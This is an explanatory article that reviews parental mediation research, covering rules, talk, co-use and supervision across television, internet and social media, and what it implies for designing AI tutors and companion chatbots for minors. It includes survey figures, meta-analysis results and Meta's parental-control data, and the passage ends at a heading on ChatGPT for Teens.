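# What Parental Mediation Research Implies for Designing AI Tutors and Companions for Minors

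## What parental mediation is and how chatbots change it

Parental mediation is what parents do to manage their children's use of media and its effects. It includes talking with children about a programme or app, setting limits on it, watching or using it together, and monitoring its use. Communication researchers developed the idea for television and later applied it to video games, phones and the internet. Some now apply it to chatbots that tutor, entertain or console minors. Companies that build such chatbots face many of the same choices as parents, such as what to forbid, what to explain and whom to tell when something goes wrong.

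A minor is anyone under 18. Those under 13 are children and those from 13 to 17 are teens. This distinction matters because the most popular chatbots set their minimum age at 13. "Parent" means any adult with day-to-day responsibility for a minor, including guardians.

### Four kinds of mediation

Suppose Lena, who is 14, uses a chatbot to revise for Friday's history test, and her father has opinions about this.

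Active mediation, which some researchers prefer to call instructive mediation, means talking with the child about the medium. For example, Lena's father asks what she learned from the chatbot about the causes of the First World War, warns her that a fluent answer can still be wrong, and shows her how to check a date in her textbook. Restrictive mediation means setting rules about how long, when, where or for what the child uses the medium, such as no chatbot after ten, in the bedroom or for writing essays. Co-use means that parent and child use the medium together, as when Lena and her father compete to answer the chatbot's practice questions. Supervision means monitoring the child's use without joining in, as when he keeps the laptop in the kitchen, where he can see the screen, or reads the chat history the next morning.

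In practice, these forms of mediation overlap. If a parent finds something odd in the history and asks the child about it, supervision has become active mediation, and the talk may well lead to a new rule. Manner matters too, since a rule given with a reason differs from the same rule given in a raised voice. *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (2013) introduced a questionnaire that measures parents' style separately from how often they restrict or discuss media. Adolescents can rate that style as autonomy-supportive, controlling or inconsistent.

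### From television to chatbots

Three of the four kinds come from a telephone survey. For *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation*, Valkenburg, Krcmar and colleagues (1999) asked 519 Dutch parents what they did when their children watched television. A principal components analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, produced three styles: restrictive mediation, instructive mediation and "social coviewing". The questionnaire has five questions for each style, all listed on the *Television Mediation Scale* page of CCAM, a media research centre in Amsterdam. Parents answer never, rarely, sometimes or often to items such as explaining the motives of characters, specifying in advance which programmes a child may watch, or laughing together at something on screen. The communication researcher Amy Nathanson proposed much the same division that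 year, but called the instructive style "active".

The internet fitted the scheme less well. Livingstone and Helsper (2008), in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, noted that computers of that time were awkward to share because they had a small screen and a single mouse and were often kept in a small or private room. A glance from the doorway also revealed little when several windows were open. The paper used a British survey from early 2004 of 1,511 people aged 9 to 19 and 906 parents. Parents of the 12- to 17-year-olds practised on average seven or eight of the 24 kinds of mediation listed. A similar statistical grouping now produced four clusters: active co-use, which combined talking and sharing; restrictions on interaction with other people; technical restrictions such as filters; and monitoring, which had become a separate strategy.

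Lynn Schofield Clark widened parental mediation theory in 2011. According to *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), she wanted it to cover the emotional labour of digital family life and children's agency. She also added a strategy called participatory learning, in which parents and children use a medium together and parents learn from their children as well. This strategy suits chatbots, which children may understand better than their parents do.

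*Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) extended mediation research to generative AI. It analysed interviews with 12 American families, each with a child aged 8 to 18 and a ChatGPT account that parent and child shared. The video interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and covered first reactions, shared uses, arguments over the account and safety worries. The table lists the parents' mediation strategies beside their television predecessors. Most families combined two or three strategies, and one used none.

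| Kind of mediation | Example from the 1999 television questionnaire | Example from the ChatGPT families | Families out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Explaining what something on TV really means | Discussing rules for ChatGPT, or its risks | 3 |
| Restrictive | Forbidding certain programmes | Requiring permission before each use | 6 |
| Co-use | Watching together for fun | Checking maths together, writing stories, playing cards with ChatGPT as third player | 9 |
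| Supervision | None | Reading the history, screening questions, allowing use only on shared devices | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues propose that a parent's strategy and view of AI shape each other, and that technical skill, communication habits and existing house rules affect both. During the interview, one child typed a parent's phone number into Google and ChatGPT. Google returned personal details but ChatGPT returned nothing, which fitted the family's greater trust in ChatGPT. The researchers sort the families into six profiles: skeptical, cautious, hands-on, together, trusting and independent. These differ in how much control parents exert, how far the family trusts ChatGPT's safeguards and information, and how often parent and child use it together.

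The six profiles come from 12 families, so they provide a vocabulary for describing mediation but don't show how common each profile is in the population. The parents were comfortable with technology, 71% had at least a bachelor's degree, and the children answered with a parent present. ChatGPT also had no parental controls when these families described their habits. The count for co-use is high partly because the study recruited families who shared an account. Berkane and colleagues found co-use in about four of 139 Reddit posts by parents about AI companions (3%).

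### Tutor, assistant, companion

An AI tutor is a chatbot, or a mode of one, meant to help a student learn, such as Khanmigo. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, takes almost any request. An AI companion is a chatbot that its makers designed, or its user has adopted, for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. Character.AI and Replika were designed as companions. Including chatbots that users adopt as companions makes the category hard to police, because any general assistant can qualify. Berkane and colleagues accordingly counted posts about ChatGPT whenever the writer described venting to it or relying on it for support.

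Lena could pass through all three in an evening. At seven she has the chatbot quiz her on the Treaty of Versailles, at eight she asks it for ideas for her cousin's birthday, and at eleven, lying awake and sure that she will fail, she asks it whether everything will be all right. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a real 15-year-old in Texas who uses chatbots for practice questions and, before a chemistry test, kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grades would hold.

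Usage figures suggest that most of this happens on general assistants. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. When asked which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% a Google product, and 4% an educational tool. Companion apps also have far fewer users than assistants. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports the Pew Research Center's finding that 59% of American teens had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. A house rule against companion apps therefore doesn't cover most of the places where a teen might confide in a chatbot, and the designer of a homework helper has to expect personal questions late at night.

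### What a chatbot changes

Two of the five restrictive questions in the 1999 questionnaire concern programmes that a parent forbids or approves by name. A parent can do this because the programme exists before the child sees it. Social media made this harder, since no parent can preview a feed, but a post still exists apart from its viewer, and other people can see, rate and report it. A chatbot generates each reply from what the child has just typed, so a parent has nothing to preview. In one family that Zhang and colleagues interviewed, the children instead brought each question to a parent, who judged whether it was fit to ask. This takes a lot of work and leaves the answer unchecked. Parents can approve a product, a topic or an hour of the day, but only the company that runs the chatbot can act on a reply before the minor reads it.

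Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than family television was. Someone walking past sees only a screen of text. Common Sense Media found that 78% of young AI users access it on their own phone, computer or tablet. It also found that 44% use a school device (some use both), which settings on a home router or a parent's phone may not cover.

Berkane and colleagues examined what signs of teenagers' chatbot use a parent could notice. They coded 1,628 Reddit posts from 2023 to 2026, 139 of them by parents and nearly all the rest from teenagers' forums. They argue that parents notice a kind of use either because it leaves a trace outside the chat, such as hours of late-night use, or because its content stands out in the log, such as sexual messages. Venting about a fight with a friend leaves no such trace and reads like any other conversation. The counts fit this argument. Teenagers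 most often described emotional support or advice (31% of their posts, against 19% of parents' posts), while parents most often described romantic or sexual chat (36% of their posts, against 25% of teenagers' posts). However, the two groups are not from the same families, and parents who post have often just found something alarming, so the percentages are better evidence of what leads parents to post than of what parents in general know.

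A chatbot's makers can set it to do a version of each kind of mediation itself: add an explanation, refuse a request, play the partner in a game, or send an alert to a parent. A television set could not explain a scene to a child, decline to show it, or call the parents. A chatbot's makers can also let it receive a teen's confidences without telling anyone. Among minors who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support.

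Berkane and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which teenagers expected conversational agents to be good listeners and keep secrets, because such agents are outside the human social world. Users also have some control over how a chatbot responds. A child in one of the ChatGPT families described asking whether Santa is real and being told no, then getting a yes by asking the chatbot to play along for a 3-year-old.

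Parents in those interviews mostly did not see the AI as an actor in its own right. Eight of the 12 families trusted generative AI more than other technologies, and one parent had few privacy worries because "it's just him and the AI interacting". The absence of another person is a good reason to worry less about predators, but it doesn't show that the AI's replies are safe.

### How many minors use chatbots, and what parents know

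Use begins well before the official minimum age and rises through the teens, as the March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media shows.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Use some form of AI daily | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| AI users who use it on their own device | 64% | 83% | 94% |
| AI users who use it for schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
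| AI users who use it to discuss feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Other surveys show somewhat different levels of use but the same rise with age. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 minors, in which 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, and according to NPR 90% had used a chatbot. An age limit on an account does little when the account belongs to a parent. Nine of the 12 families in the ChatGPT interviews had a child aged 8 to 12.

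Estimates of emotional use vary far more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 teens and their parents for Pew in autumn 2025. Of the teens, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In the March 2026 survey, however, 37% of young AI users discussed feelings or personal problems, and in the JED survey nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in times of stress. Growth in use may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from how the questions were worded. A teen who complains to ChatGPT about a teacher has discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of that as seeking emotional support.

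Many parents don't know whether their teen uses chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents said their teen uses chatbots, while 64% of teens said they do. The gap seems to reflect uncertainty more than false confidence, since only 18% of parents said no and about three in ten were not sure. Just over half said they ever talk with their teen about chatbots, and roughly four in ten never had. Parents still had clear preferences. About eight in ten accepted teens using chatbots to find information and six in ten accepted using them for schoolwork, but fewer than a third accepted casual conversation and 18% accepted emotional support.

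Minors gave a similar account of these conversations. In the March 2026 survey, 44% said that no parent had talked with them about using AI safely, as did 34% of daily users. Parents also can't count on hearing about problems afterwards. Among chatbot users who had come across something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age (17% of the total), a third told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

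### Correlations, surveys and trials

Most findings on mediation are correlations, written r, which range from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation, 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Livingstone and Helsper found an r of 0.63 between active co-use and restrictions on online interaction, so parents who did a lot of one tended to do a lot of the other. The correlation between those restrictions and monitoring was much weaker, at 0.30. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 40% for an r of 0.63, 9% for 0.30 and 1% for 0.10.

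A correlation alone does not show what causes what. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. AI use may cause loneliness, lonely children may turn to AI, or something else may cause both. The organization's researchers acknowledge that a single survey cannot separate these explanations. Mediation research has the same problem. If Lena's father bans the chatbot at night because he caught her using it at two in the morning, a survey that week will record a strict rule and heavy use in the same house, and the rule may look like the cause of the heavy use.

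A longitudinal study questions the same people at least twice, so researchers can see whether strict rules in the first round precede a rise or a fall in use by the second. This helps establish the order of events, but a hidden third factor can still drive both the rules and the use. A randomised trial deals with hidden factors by assigning people to groups at random. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, and any later gap too large for luck is the effect of the treatment. Researchers can't randomly assign teens to strict parents, but they can randomly assign parents to a workshop, and a company could randomly give half of its new teen accounts one default setting and the other half another.

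## Which kinds of mediation reduce harm, and by how much

On average, children whose parents mediate their media use come to slightly less harm than other children. The size of the difference depends on what the parents do and which harm researchers measure. Setting rules is mainly associated with less time on media, while talking with children about media is associated with fewer harms such as aggression or drug use. Most of the studies are surveys taken at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether the parents cause the difference. The studies also cover television, games, phones and social media, so chatbot designers have to extrapolate to a new medium.

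### Rules for time, talk for risks

In *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016) ran three meta-analyses on a total of 57 studies, one each for restrictive mediation, active mediation and co-viewing. The outcomes were children's media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Restriction had an average correlation of −0.06 with these outcomes, so children whose parents restricted media more scored slightly lower on them. Active mediation had no significant relation to the outcomes overall, but it correlated with less aggression (−0.08), less sexual behaviour (−0.06) and less substance use (−0.11).

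The average for co-viewing was +0.09, meaning that children whose parents watched with them more often showed slightly more of the unwanted outcomes. This may be partly because time a family spends watching television together counts as media use for the child. A parent who laughs along with a fight scene may also seem to approve of it. The average can't separate these explanations.

A correlation of −0.06 between parental strictness and aggression is small. If 200 children were split evenly into a group with stricter parents and a group with more lenient parents, about 47 of the strict group and 53 of the lenient group would be in the more aggressive half of all 200. With no correlation, the count would be about 50 in each group. The gap is smaller for rarer outcomes. If only 10 children in 100 had the problem, the same correlation would give about 8 cases per 100 in the strict group and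 12 in the lenient group. Such a gap would matter across a million teenagers if the rules caused it, but it predicts almost nothing for a single family.

*Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) separates time spent on media from media-related risk, which Collier's average for restriction combines. It pools 122 independent correlations from 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction reduced children's media time more than talk did, but talk and co-use reduced media-related risks more than restriction did. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (Wang, 2026) lists cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content among these risks. The effects of restriction and talk also varied with the child's age, the kind of risk, the medium and the culture.

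A parent or designer can therefore succeed in limiting a child's use but fail to reduce harm. If Lena's father caps her chatbot use at half an hour and she keeps to it, that is weaker evidence than he may think that the half hour is safe.

### Compulsive use and the case for warmth

Problematic internet use is use that a person can't control despite the harm it does. Researchers measure it with symptom questionnaires that ask about, for example, loss of control or quarrels with family. *The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting* (Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues, 2022) pooled 40 reports with 91,312 participants and counted compulsive gaming and smartphone use as forms of it. The paper examined parents' rules and conversations about media alongside two general features of parenting, warmth and control. Warmth is how supportive and attuned parents are, and control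 is how much they supervise and discipline their children. Authoritative parents show a lot of both.

| What parents do | Samples | Participants | Average correlation with problematic use | Likely range in a new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 24 | 58,401 | −0.17 | −0.32 to −0.02 |
| Control in general | 10 | 12,199 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.16 |
| Authoritative parenting | 8 | 5,431 | −0.12 | −0.37 to 0.14 |
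| Talk about media | 11 | 30,545 | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.13 |
| Rules about media | 16 | 36,997 | 0.01 | −0.41 to 0.42 |

Warmth has the strongest relation in the table and the most dependable one, since its entire likely range is below zero. By the 200-children arithmetic, that is 17 fewer children per hundred in the worse half. The average for rules is almost exactly zero, but the range is very wide. Strict homes have far less problematic use in some populations and far more in others, so the average is not evidence that rules do nothing.

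Among teenagers over 14, restriction was associated with more problematic use (0.25), and Lukavská and colleagues advise parents of older adolescents to use restrictions cautiously. That estimate comes from only two reports, with 3,405 participants in total. Both studied compulsive gaming in Asia, so the estimate is weak evidence about restricting American teenagers' use of homework chatbots.

Another meta-analysis pooled 41 studies of problematic media use among 47,264 children and young people. In the initial analysis, problematic use was significantly related to talk and co-use but not to rules. The relationships became more complex when the researchers divided the studies into subgroups, so the initial result is a poor basis for ranking the three strategies.

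Tan and colleagues (2025) combined the most studies, 88 published between 2008 and 2024. Their three-level meta-analysis accounts for the similarity among results from the same study. *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being*, a conference summary of part of this work, reports 639 results. Children's positive digital wellbeing was more strongly associated with what the researchers call positive mediation than with negative mediation or co-use. Wang, however, reports that co-use was the most protective strategy against negative outcomes. Tan and colleagues concluded that no single approach improves every part of children's digital wellbeing.

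### Why the averages disagree

The findings disagree most clearly on co-use. It was associated with slightly more problems in Collier's pool but was protective in Chen and Shi's and in Tan's. The pools count different outcomes, and researchers also disagree on what mediation is. *From Evidence to School Guidance* (2026), which maps the research on children's online safety, finds no shared definition or measure. Depending on the study, the term covers communication, rule-setting, monitoring or co-use. Every study in Lukavská and colleagues' pool used its own instrument for rules and talk, and some counted monitoring as a form of restriction. Two teams could survey the same families and report different effects of "restriction" only because they asked different questions.

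The medium seems to matter too. In the same pool of studies, rules were associated with more compulsive gaming (0.16) and slightly less general problematic internet use (−0.08), although a difference of this size could be chance. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* (Sevilla-Fernández, Díaz-López et al., 2025) reviewed 32 studies of minors aged 9 to 18, most of which surveyed their participants only once. On social networks, restrictive strategies reduced both time and risks more than enabling ones (talk, guidance and monitoring) did. That doesn't fit Chen and Shi's finding that rules work better for reducing time and talk works better for reducing risks. The reviewers thought it unclear whether any one type of strategy, or a combination, works best.

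Results also depend on who answers the questionnaire. In the 88-study pool, they varied with the source of the data and with children's sex and region. They did not vary with age, though they did in Chen and Shi's pool. In 21 of the 22 studies of warmth that Lukavská and colleagues pooled, the same child described both the parents and the problematic use. A teenager who is miserable that week may answer both sets of questions gloomily, which would make warmth look more protective than it is. For rules, a third of the studies asked the parents instead. Some of the gap between warmth and rules may therefore come from who answered the questions.

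These averages can also understate the benefit of talk. *A matter of style*, a paper on media violence, explains that rules are meant to reduce how much violence a child sees, whereas talk is meant to change how that violence affects the child. If talk helps children who watch many violent films but makes no difference to children who watch none, a correlation between talk and aggression across all children will understate the benefit to those who need it. Researchers can look for the effect by comparing how closely violent viewing is linked to aggression in homes with a lot of talk and in homes with little. The same paper reports, though, that studies do not consistently find that either rules or talk reduce aggression.

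### When the trouble comes before the rule

These averages can confuse cause and effect, just as a survey could mistake Lena's father's night-time ban for the cause of the heavy use he was reacting to. Parents act partly because of their own view of media. Wang, Lwin and colleagues pooled 32 studies of what leads parents to set rules or talk about media, with over 21,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.16 between this mediation and parents' negative attitude to media. This is larger than any of Collier's correlations between mediation and what happens to the child. Parents are probably also responding in large part to the child's own behaviour.

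An invented town of 100 teenagers shows how badly this can mislead. Say 20 of them use a chatbot compulsively at night, and the parents of 15 of these notice and ban it after ten o'clock. Among the other 80 teenagers, 20 have the same ban because their parents are strict about most things. Suppose the ban works fairly well, and 5 of the 15 stop. A researcher who surveys the town a month later finds 10 compulsive users among the 35 teenagers with a ban (29%) and 5 among the 65 without one (8%). The correlation between having a ban and using the chatbot compulsively is 0.28, even though the ban helped five teenagers and harmed none. Lukavská and colleagues found a slightly lower correlation, 0.25, for restriction and older teens.

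A real town could instead have the same figures because bans made teenagers more defiant. Mayen and Camerini (2025), in *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy*, describe both possibilities. Parents may restrict because a problem already exists, and teenagers who find a rule arbitrary may secretly extend their screen time or seek out what their parents forbade. Evidence on warmth has the same weakness, since parents find it easier to be warm towards a teenager whose screen use isn't causing problems. Only two of the studies in Lukavská's pool controlled for each child's initial level of problematic use.

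### Experiments and parent training

Experiments avoid this problem, and the classic ones concern violent television. In *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, Nathanson and Cantor (2000) studied 351 American schoolchildren in grades 2 to 6 (roughly ages 7 to 12). The mediation encouraged children to involve themselves in what happens to the victim of the violence, without shortening or forbidding the cartoon. As the title indicates, this weakened the cartoon's tendency to make children aggressive.

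Other experiments gave more mixed results. *Media and Violence* (2003), a review of ways to reduce the effect of violent programmes, concludes that adults' comments before or during viewing can make children less aggressive under some circumstances. Longer media literacy courses, which teach children to analyse what they watch, could change attitudes to media violence but reduced aggressive behaviour in only a few cases. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, another review from 2003, describes the research as sparse and concludes that parental mediation probably helps, but that media literacy teaching on its own does not.

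The gap between attitude and behaviour matters for chatbots. A child who can explain what is wrong with a violent scene may still copy it, and a teenager who can explain that a companion chatbot has no feelings may still tell it things she tells nobody else. Asking teenagers whether they understood a warning label therefore tests only their attitudes, not whether the label changes their behaviour.

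Trials of parent training come closest to an experiment on mediation at home. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, 2025) reviews 11 studies, published between 2012 and 2024, of programmes that teach parents to keep children safe with digital technology. Control families got no programme or were put on a waiting list. Five randomised trials measured children's screen time, and their pooled effect was a Hedges' g of −0.47. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much children ordinarily differ from one another. At −0.47, about 68 of every 100 children in trained families would have less screen time than the average child in untrained families, compared with 50 if the training did nothing. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.23, nearly four times the size of Collier's average for restriction.

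The trials are weak evidence that mediation works much better than surveys suggest. Their results varied widely, and the likely range for the average effect runs from −0.85, which is large, to −0.08, which is tiny. Of the six randomised trials whose quality the review assessed, only two clearly kept parents unaware of which group they were in. Parents who have just finished a course about screen time have a reason to give a low estimate of their own child's. The review's pooled figure for three non-randomised studies is unusable, because its likely range runs from −4.36 to 8.16.

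The studies also measured a narrow range of outcomes, mostly screen time and bullying, and the review recommends research on other risks. Parents' knowledge and skills improved. The trials support Chen and Shi's finding that parents can reduce screen time, but they don't settle whether this reduced harm.

Parents' own screen time also fell, which may explain part of the change in their children. *Parental risk factors and moderators of prolonged digital use*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies and 54,334 young children, found a correlation of 0.24 between parents' digital use and prolonged use by preschoolers. That is several times the pooled average for rules, although preschoolers copy their parents more readily than 15-year-olds do. *Parenting and Digital Media*, by Coyne, Radesky and colleagues, also lists parents' own media use and the parent–child relationship, along with mediation, as factors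 that can shape how media affect children.

### Rules and talk in the same home

Most of these studies treat rules and talk separately, although many parents use both or neither. Latent profile analysis is a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, so researchers can compare combinations of rules and talk. Two recent studies applied it to surveys that questioned the same adolescents three times.

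Wang analysed school surveys of 9,881 adolescents in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal, taken each spring from 2021 to 2023. The adolescents described what their parents did. In the first round, 40% had disengaged parents, who set few rules and talked little, 35% had parents who did a moderate amount of both, and 24% had parents who did a lot of both. No group had parents who set strict rules but talked little. Disengagement was most common in Estonia (58%) and least common in Portugal (23%).

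Adolescents with disengaged parents were somewhat less satisfied with life, averaging 3.26 on a four-point scale, against 3.43 for those with moderately active parents and 3.47 for those with highly active ones. Wang reads the results as a threshold, meaning that most of the benefit comes from having some engagement at all and little from having more. The results for life satisfaction, family support and sensation seeking fit this reading. For negative feelings and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability), however, only the highly active group did better, and the moderate group resembled the disengaged one. The moderate group is also unreliable, since only 35% of its members stayed in it when Wang sorted the adolescents by a different method.

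All these differences are small, and the grouping accounts for about 1% to 2% of the variation in the outcomes. Wang cites an analysis of data from 16 European countries in which family environment and socioeconomic status accounted for 43% of the variation in life satisfaction, while enabling mediation accounted for 1%.

The share of disengaged parents rose from 36% to 54% in two years, with increases in all six countries. About 93% of disengaged parents were still disengaged a year later. Wang concludes that programmes for parents should start when children are 10 to 13. That timing is reasonable, but Wang compared the adolescents' wellbeing only in the first round, so the study can't show that a parent's withdrawal made any teenager worse off. Some parents may have withdrawn because their teenager resisted, which would also fit the higher sensation seeking in the disengaged group. Only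 42% of the first-round participants were still answering in the third.

Mayen and Camerini followed 717 Swiss adolescents from an average age of 13.5 in 2018 to 16 in 2020 and asked 19 questions about rules, talk and supervision. The parents fell into groups much like Wang's: enforcing and engaged (about 16% at the start), hands-off (44%) and moderate (40%). Mental health did not differ between the groups, except that teenagers with enforcing and engaged parents reported more trouble paying attention, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Close supervision may be distracting, but it seems at least as likely that parents supervise distracted teenagers more closely.

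The researchers had expected strict, rule-bound mediation to go with less autonomy, the sense of running one's own life. Instead, adolescents with enforcing and engaged parents scored 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with moderate parents, and 0.31 higher than those with hands-off parents, though the second difference could be chance. Mayen and Camerini suggest that clear boundaries together with open talk give adolescents a framework for making choices. The data also allow other explanations, because they measured autonomy only in the last round. The grouping and a measure of the tendency to give socially approved answers together accounted for about 2% of the variation in autonomy.

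Neither study favours a particular mixture of rules and talk. Wang also cites a survey of 4,371 Spanish students, in which those whose parents used a lot of every kind of mediation had the least screen time. The researchers judged the amount of mediation more relevant than the strategy. The evidence against parents doing nothing is a little stronger than the evidence for any one mixture, but it leaves the same doubt about cause and effect.

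### What a chatbot designer may infer

Giving parents a new rule to set or a new thing to discuss will probably change harm only slightly on average, with large differences between families. A company that relies on parental settings for most of the protection is expecting more of parents than they have been shown able to do in fifty years of television and two decades of the internet. A company should also define success in advance. Fewer minutes with a companion chatbot would show that a time limit held, but if the company cares about dependence or bad advice, it has to measure those separately.

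Of all this evidence, the experiments on comments are the closest to something a chatbot could do itself, since its makers can have it explain a false claim or a disturbing scene as soon as a child encounters it. But in the experiments an adult commented on a cartoon that someone else had made, whereas a chatbot commenting on its own reply would produce both the content and the comment. The children were also of primary-school age, and violence was the only harm studied. The idea is promising enough to test, but designers have no grounds yet for advertising it as a safeguard.

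The meta-analyses hardly address supervision, an obvious feature for chatbot companies to sell to parents. Collier and colleagues pooled restriction, talk and co-viewing, as did Chen and Shi. Lukavská and colleagues excluded monitoring except where a study had mixed it into its measure of rules. Wang used a single question about checking what the child does online, and only to validate the groups. The averages for rules or talk are therefore not evidence for or against showing parents their child's conversations with a chatbot.

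The findings on co-use are also hard to apply to chatbots. The +0.09 for co-viewing comes from children watching films and programmes that exist whether or not a parent is in the room, and it counts the watching itself as an outcome. It gives no reason to think that a father harms his daughter by checking her algebra with her on a chatbot. Chen and Shi's more favourable result for co-use does not show that using a companion chatbot together is safe, because the risks they pooled did not include a product that flatters a lonely teenager. With a companion, the risk may lie in the attachment itself. Unlike a rule against violent programmes, which removes the violence, a limit of half an hour a day leaves the attachment in place and may make that time more precious.

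For the design of AI tutors, the largest gap in this research is evidence about benefits. Sevilla-Fernández and colleagues found no study of whether mediation helps minors benefit more from social networks, and most other studies measure only harms and hours of use. Restriction looks best when researchers measure hours. If a half-hour cap also cuts a student's revision for a history test, the cap will still count as a success in a study that measures only hours.

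## Deciding what must work without a parent

The averages for rules and talk describe what happens when parents mediate. Many parents don't mediate, or don't mediate the product their child is using, so a company building a chatbot for minors has to decide which safeguards must work without a parent. Default protections apply without any action by a parent. Parental controls are settings that let a parent limit or observe a child's use. On ChatGPT and Instagram, the main parental controls work only after the parent and teen have connected their accounts.

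A filter against violent role-play can be on for every minor, on until a parent loosens it, or off until a parent turns it on. Only the last option leaves a child exposed when the parent does nothing, so the choice depends heavily on how many parents change the setting.

### How many families use parental controls

The Family Online Safety Institute, or FOSI (2026), surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in spring 2026. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had parental controls on the phone and 68% had at least one household rule. Of those who used controls on any device, between 81% and 86% said they worked, depending on the control. FOSI's members include Apple, Google and TikTok, and TikTok helped pay for the research, but the finding that about half of these families had no parental controls on their phones does not make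 the companies look good.

Controls inside a single app seem to reach far fewer teens. ITP Live quotes a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) that the number of supervised American teens had more than doubled in a year, but it gave no starting figure, so the share could still be small. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in August 2026 that he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on.

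There is no public figure for the number of linked ChatGPT accounts. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed it among the things outsiders didn't know in August 2026.

The same trial produced better numbers for two Instagram settings that teens could switch on themselves. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, internal documents put take-up at 1.8% for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Meta had told the public in 2021 that more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on, but that figure covered only the roughly 1.8% of accounts that had turned them on. An Instagram design director conceded that the company knew take-up would be lower if the tools were off by default. A former data scientist testified that Meta's leadership had declined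 to turn Quiet Mode on for younger teens, and that doing so would have noticeably reduced use of the app.

Mosseri's explanation was that "most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He may be right, and the data scientist may also be right that the setting was hard to find. Either way, a safeguard that people have to look for protects few of them. Meta later turned both on by default for teens.

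Researchers know less about which families don't link accounts. FOSI's summary gives no breakdown by income or education, but the way linking works suggests some answers. A parent who doesn't know that a teen uses a chatbot has no reason to link accounts, and McClain and colleagues found that many parents don't know. A teen who signed up as an adult has no teen account to link, and a 10-year-old isn't supposed to have an account at all. Linking also needs the teen's agreement, so it is probably rarest where parent and teen already get along badly.

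### What Meta's own survey found

Even when parents supervise, they may do little to limit compulsive use. Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends) was a survey of about 1,000 teens and their parents that Meta ran with the University of Chicago. American Bazaar quotes its main result, that parental and household factors had "little association with teens' reported levels of attentiveness" to their social media use. Attentiveness means roughly how deliberately teens felt they used social media. The result was the same whether parents or teens described the supervision. Teens who had lived through stressful events were less able to moderate their use.

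Meta never published the survey. It became public in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles, where a plaintiff known as KGM accused social media companies of building addictive products. Her lawyer used it to argue that the companies, rather than parents, should answer for the harm. Mosseri testified that he remembered only the project's name, although a document suggested he had approved it. Meta's lawyers replied that the survey measured whether teens felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. Meta and Google lost the case, which cost them $6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

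The lawyers had a point about the scope. MYST surveyed teens in general, but the headline of ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) presents the finding as one about addicted teens. Like most surveys of mediation, MYST also can't rule out that parents supervised more closely because a teen was already struggling.

MYST surveyed 1,000 pairs of parents and teens, and in a sample that size, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.06 in either direction. Collier and colleagues' average for restriction in earlier research was −0.06, so MYST could easily have missed an effect that small. It is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but poor evidence against a small one. It also provides no evidence on whether a parent who learns that a child is suicidal can help.

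Meta's broader defence, *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), appeared a month before the testimony and doesn't mention MYST. In it the company accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting internal documents selectively, and argues that parents know their teens best and should have the final say. But the achievements it lists are mostly defaults. Since 2024 Instagram has placed teens in accounts that limit who can contact them and what they see, and teens need a parent's permission to opt out of the standard content setting. Meta reports that teens moved into these accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, but gives no figures.

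### ChatGPT for Teens

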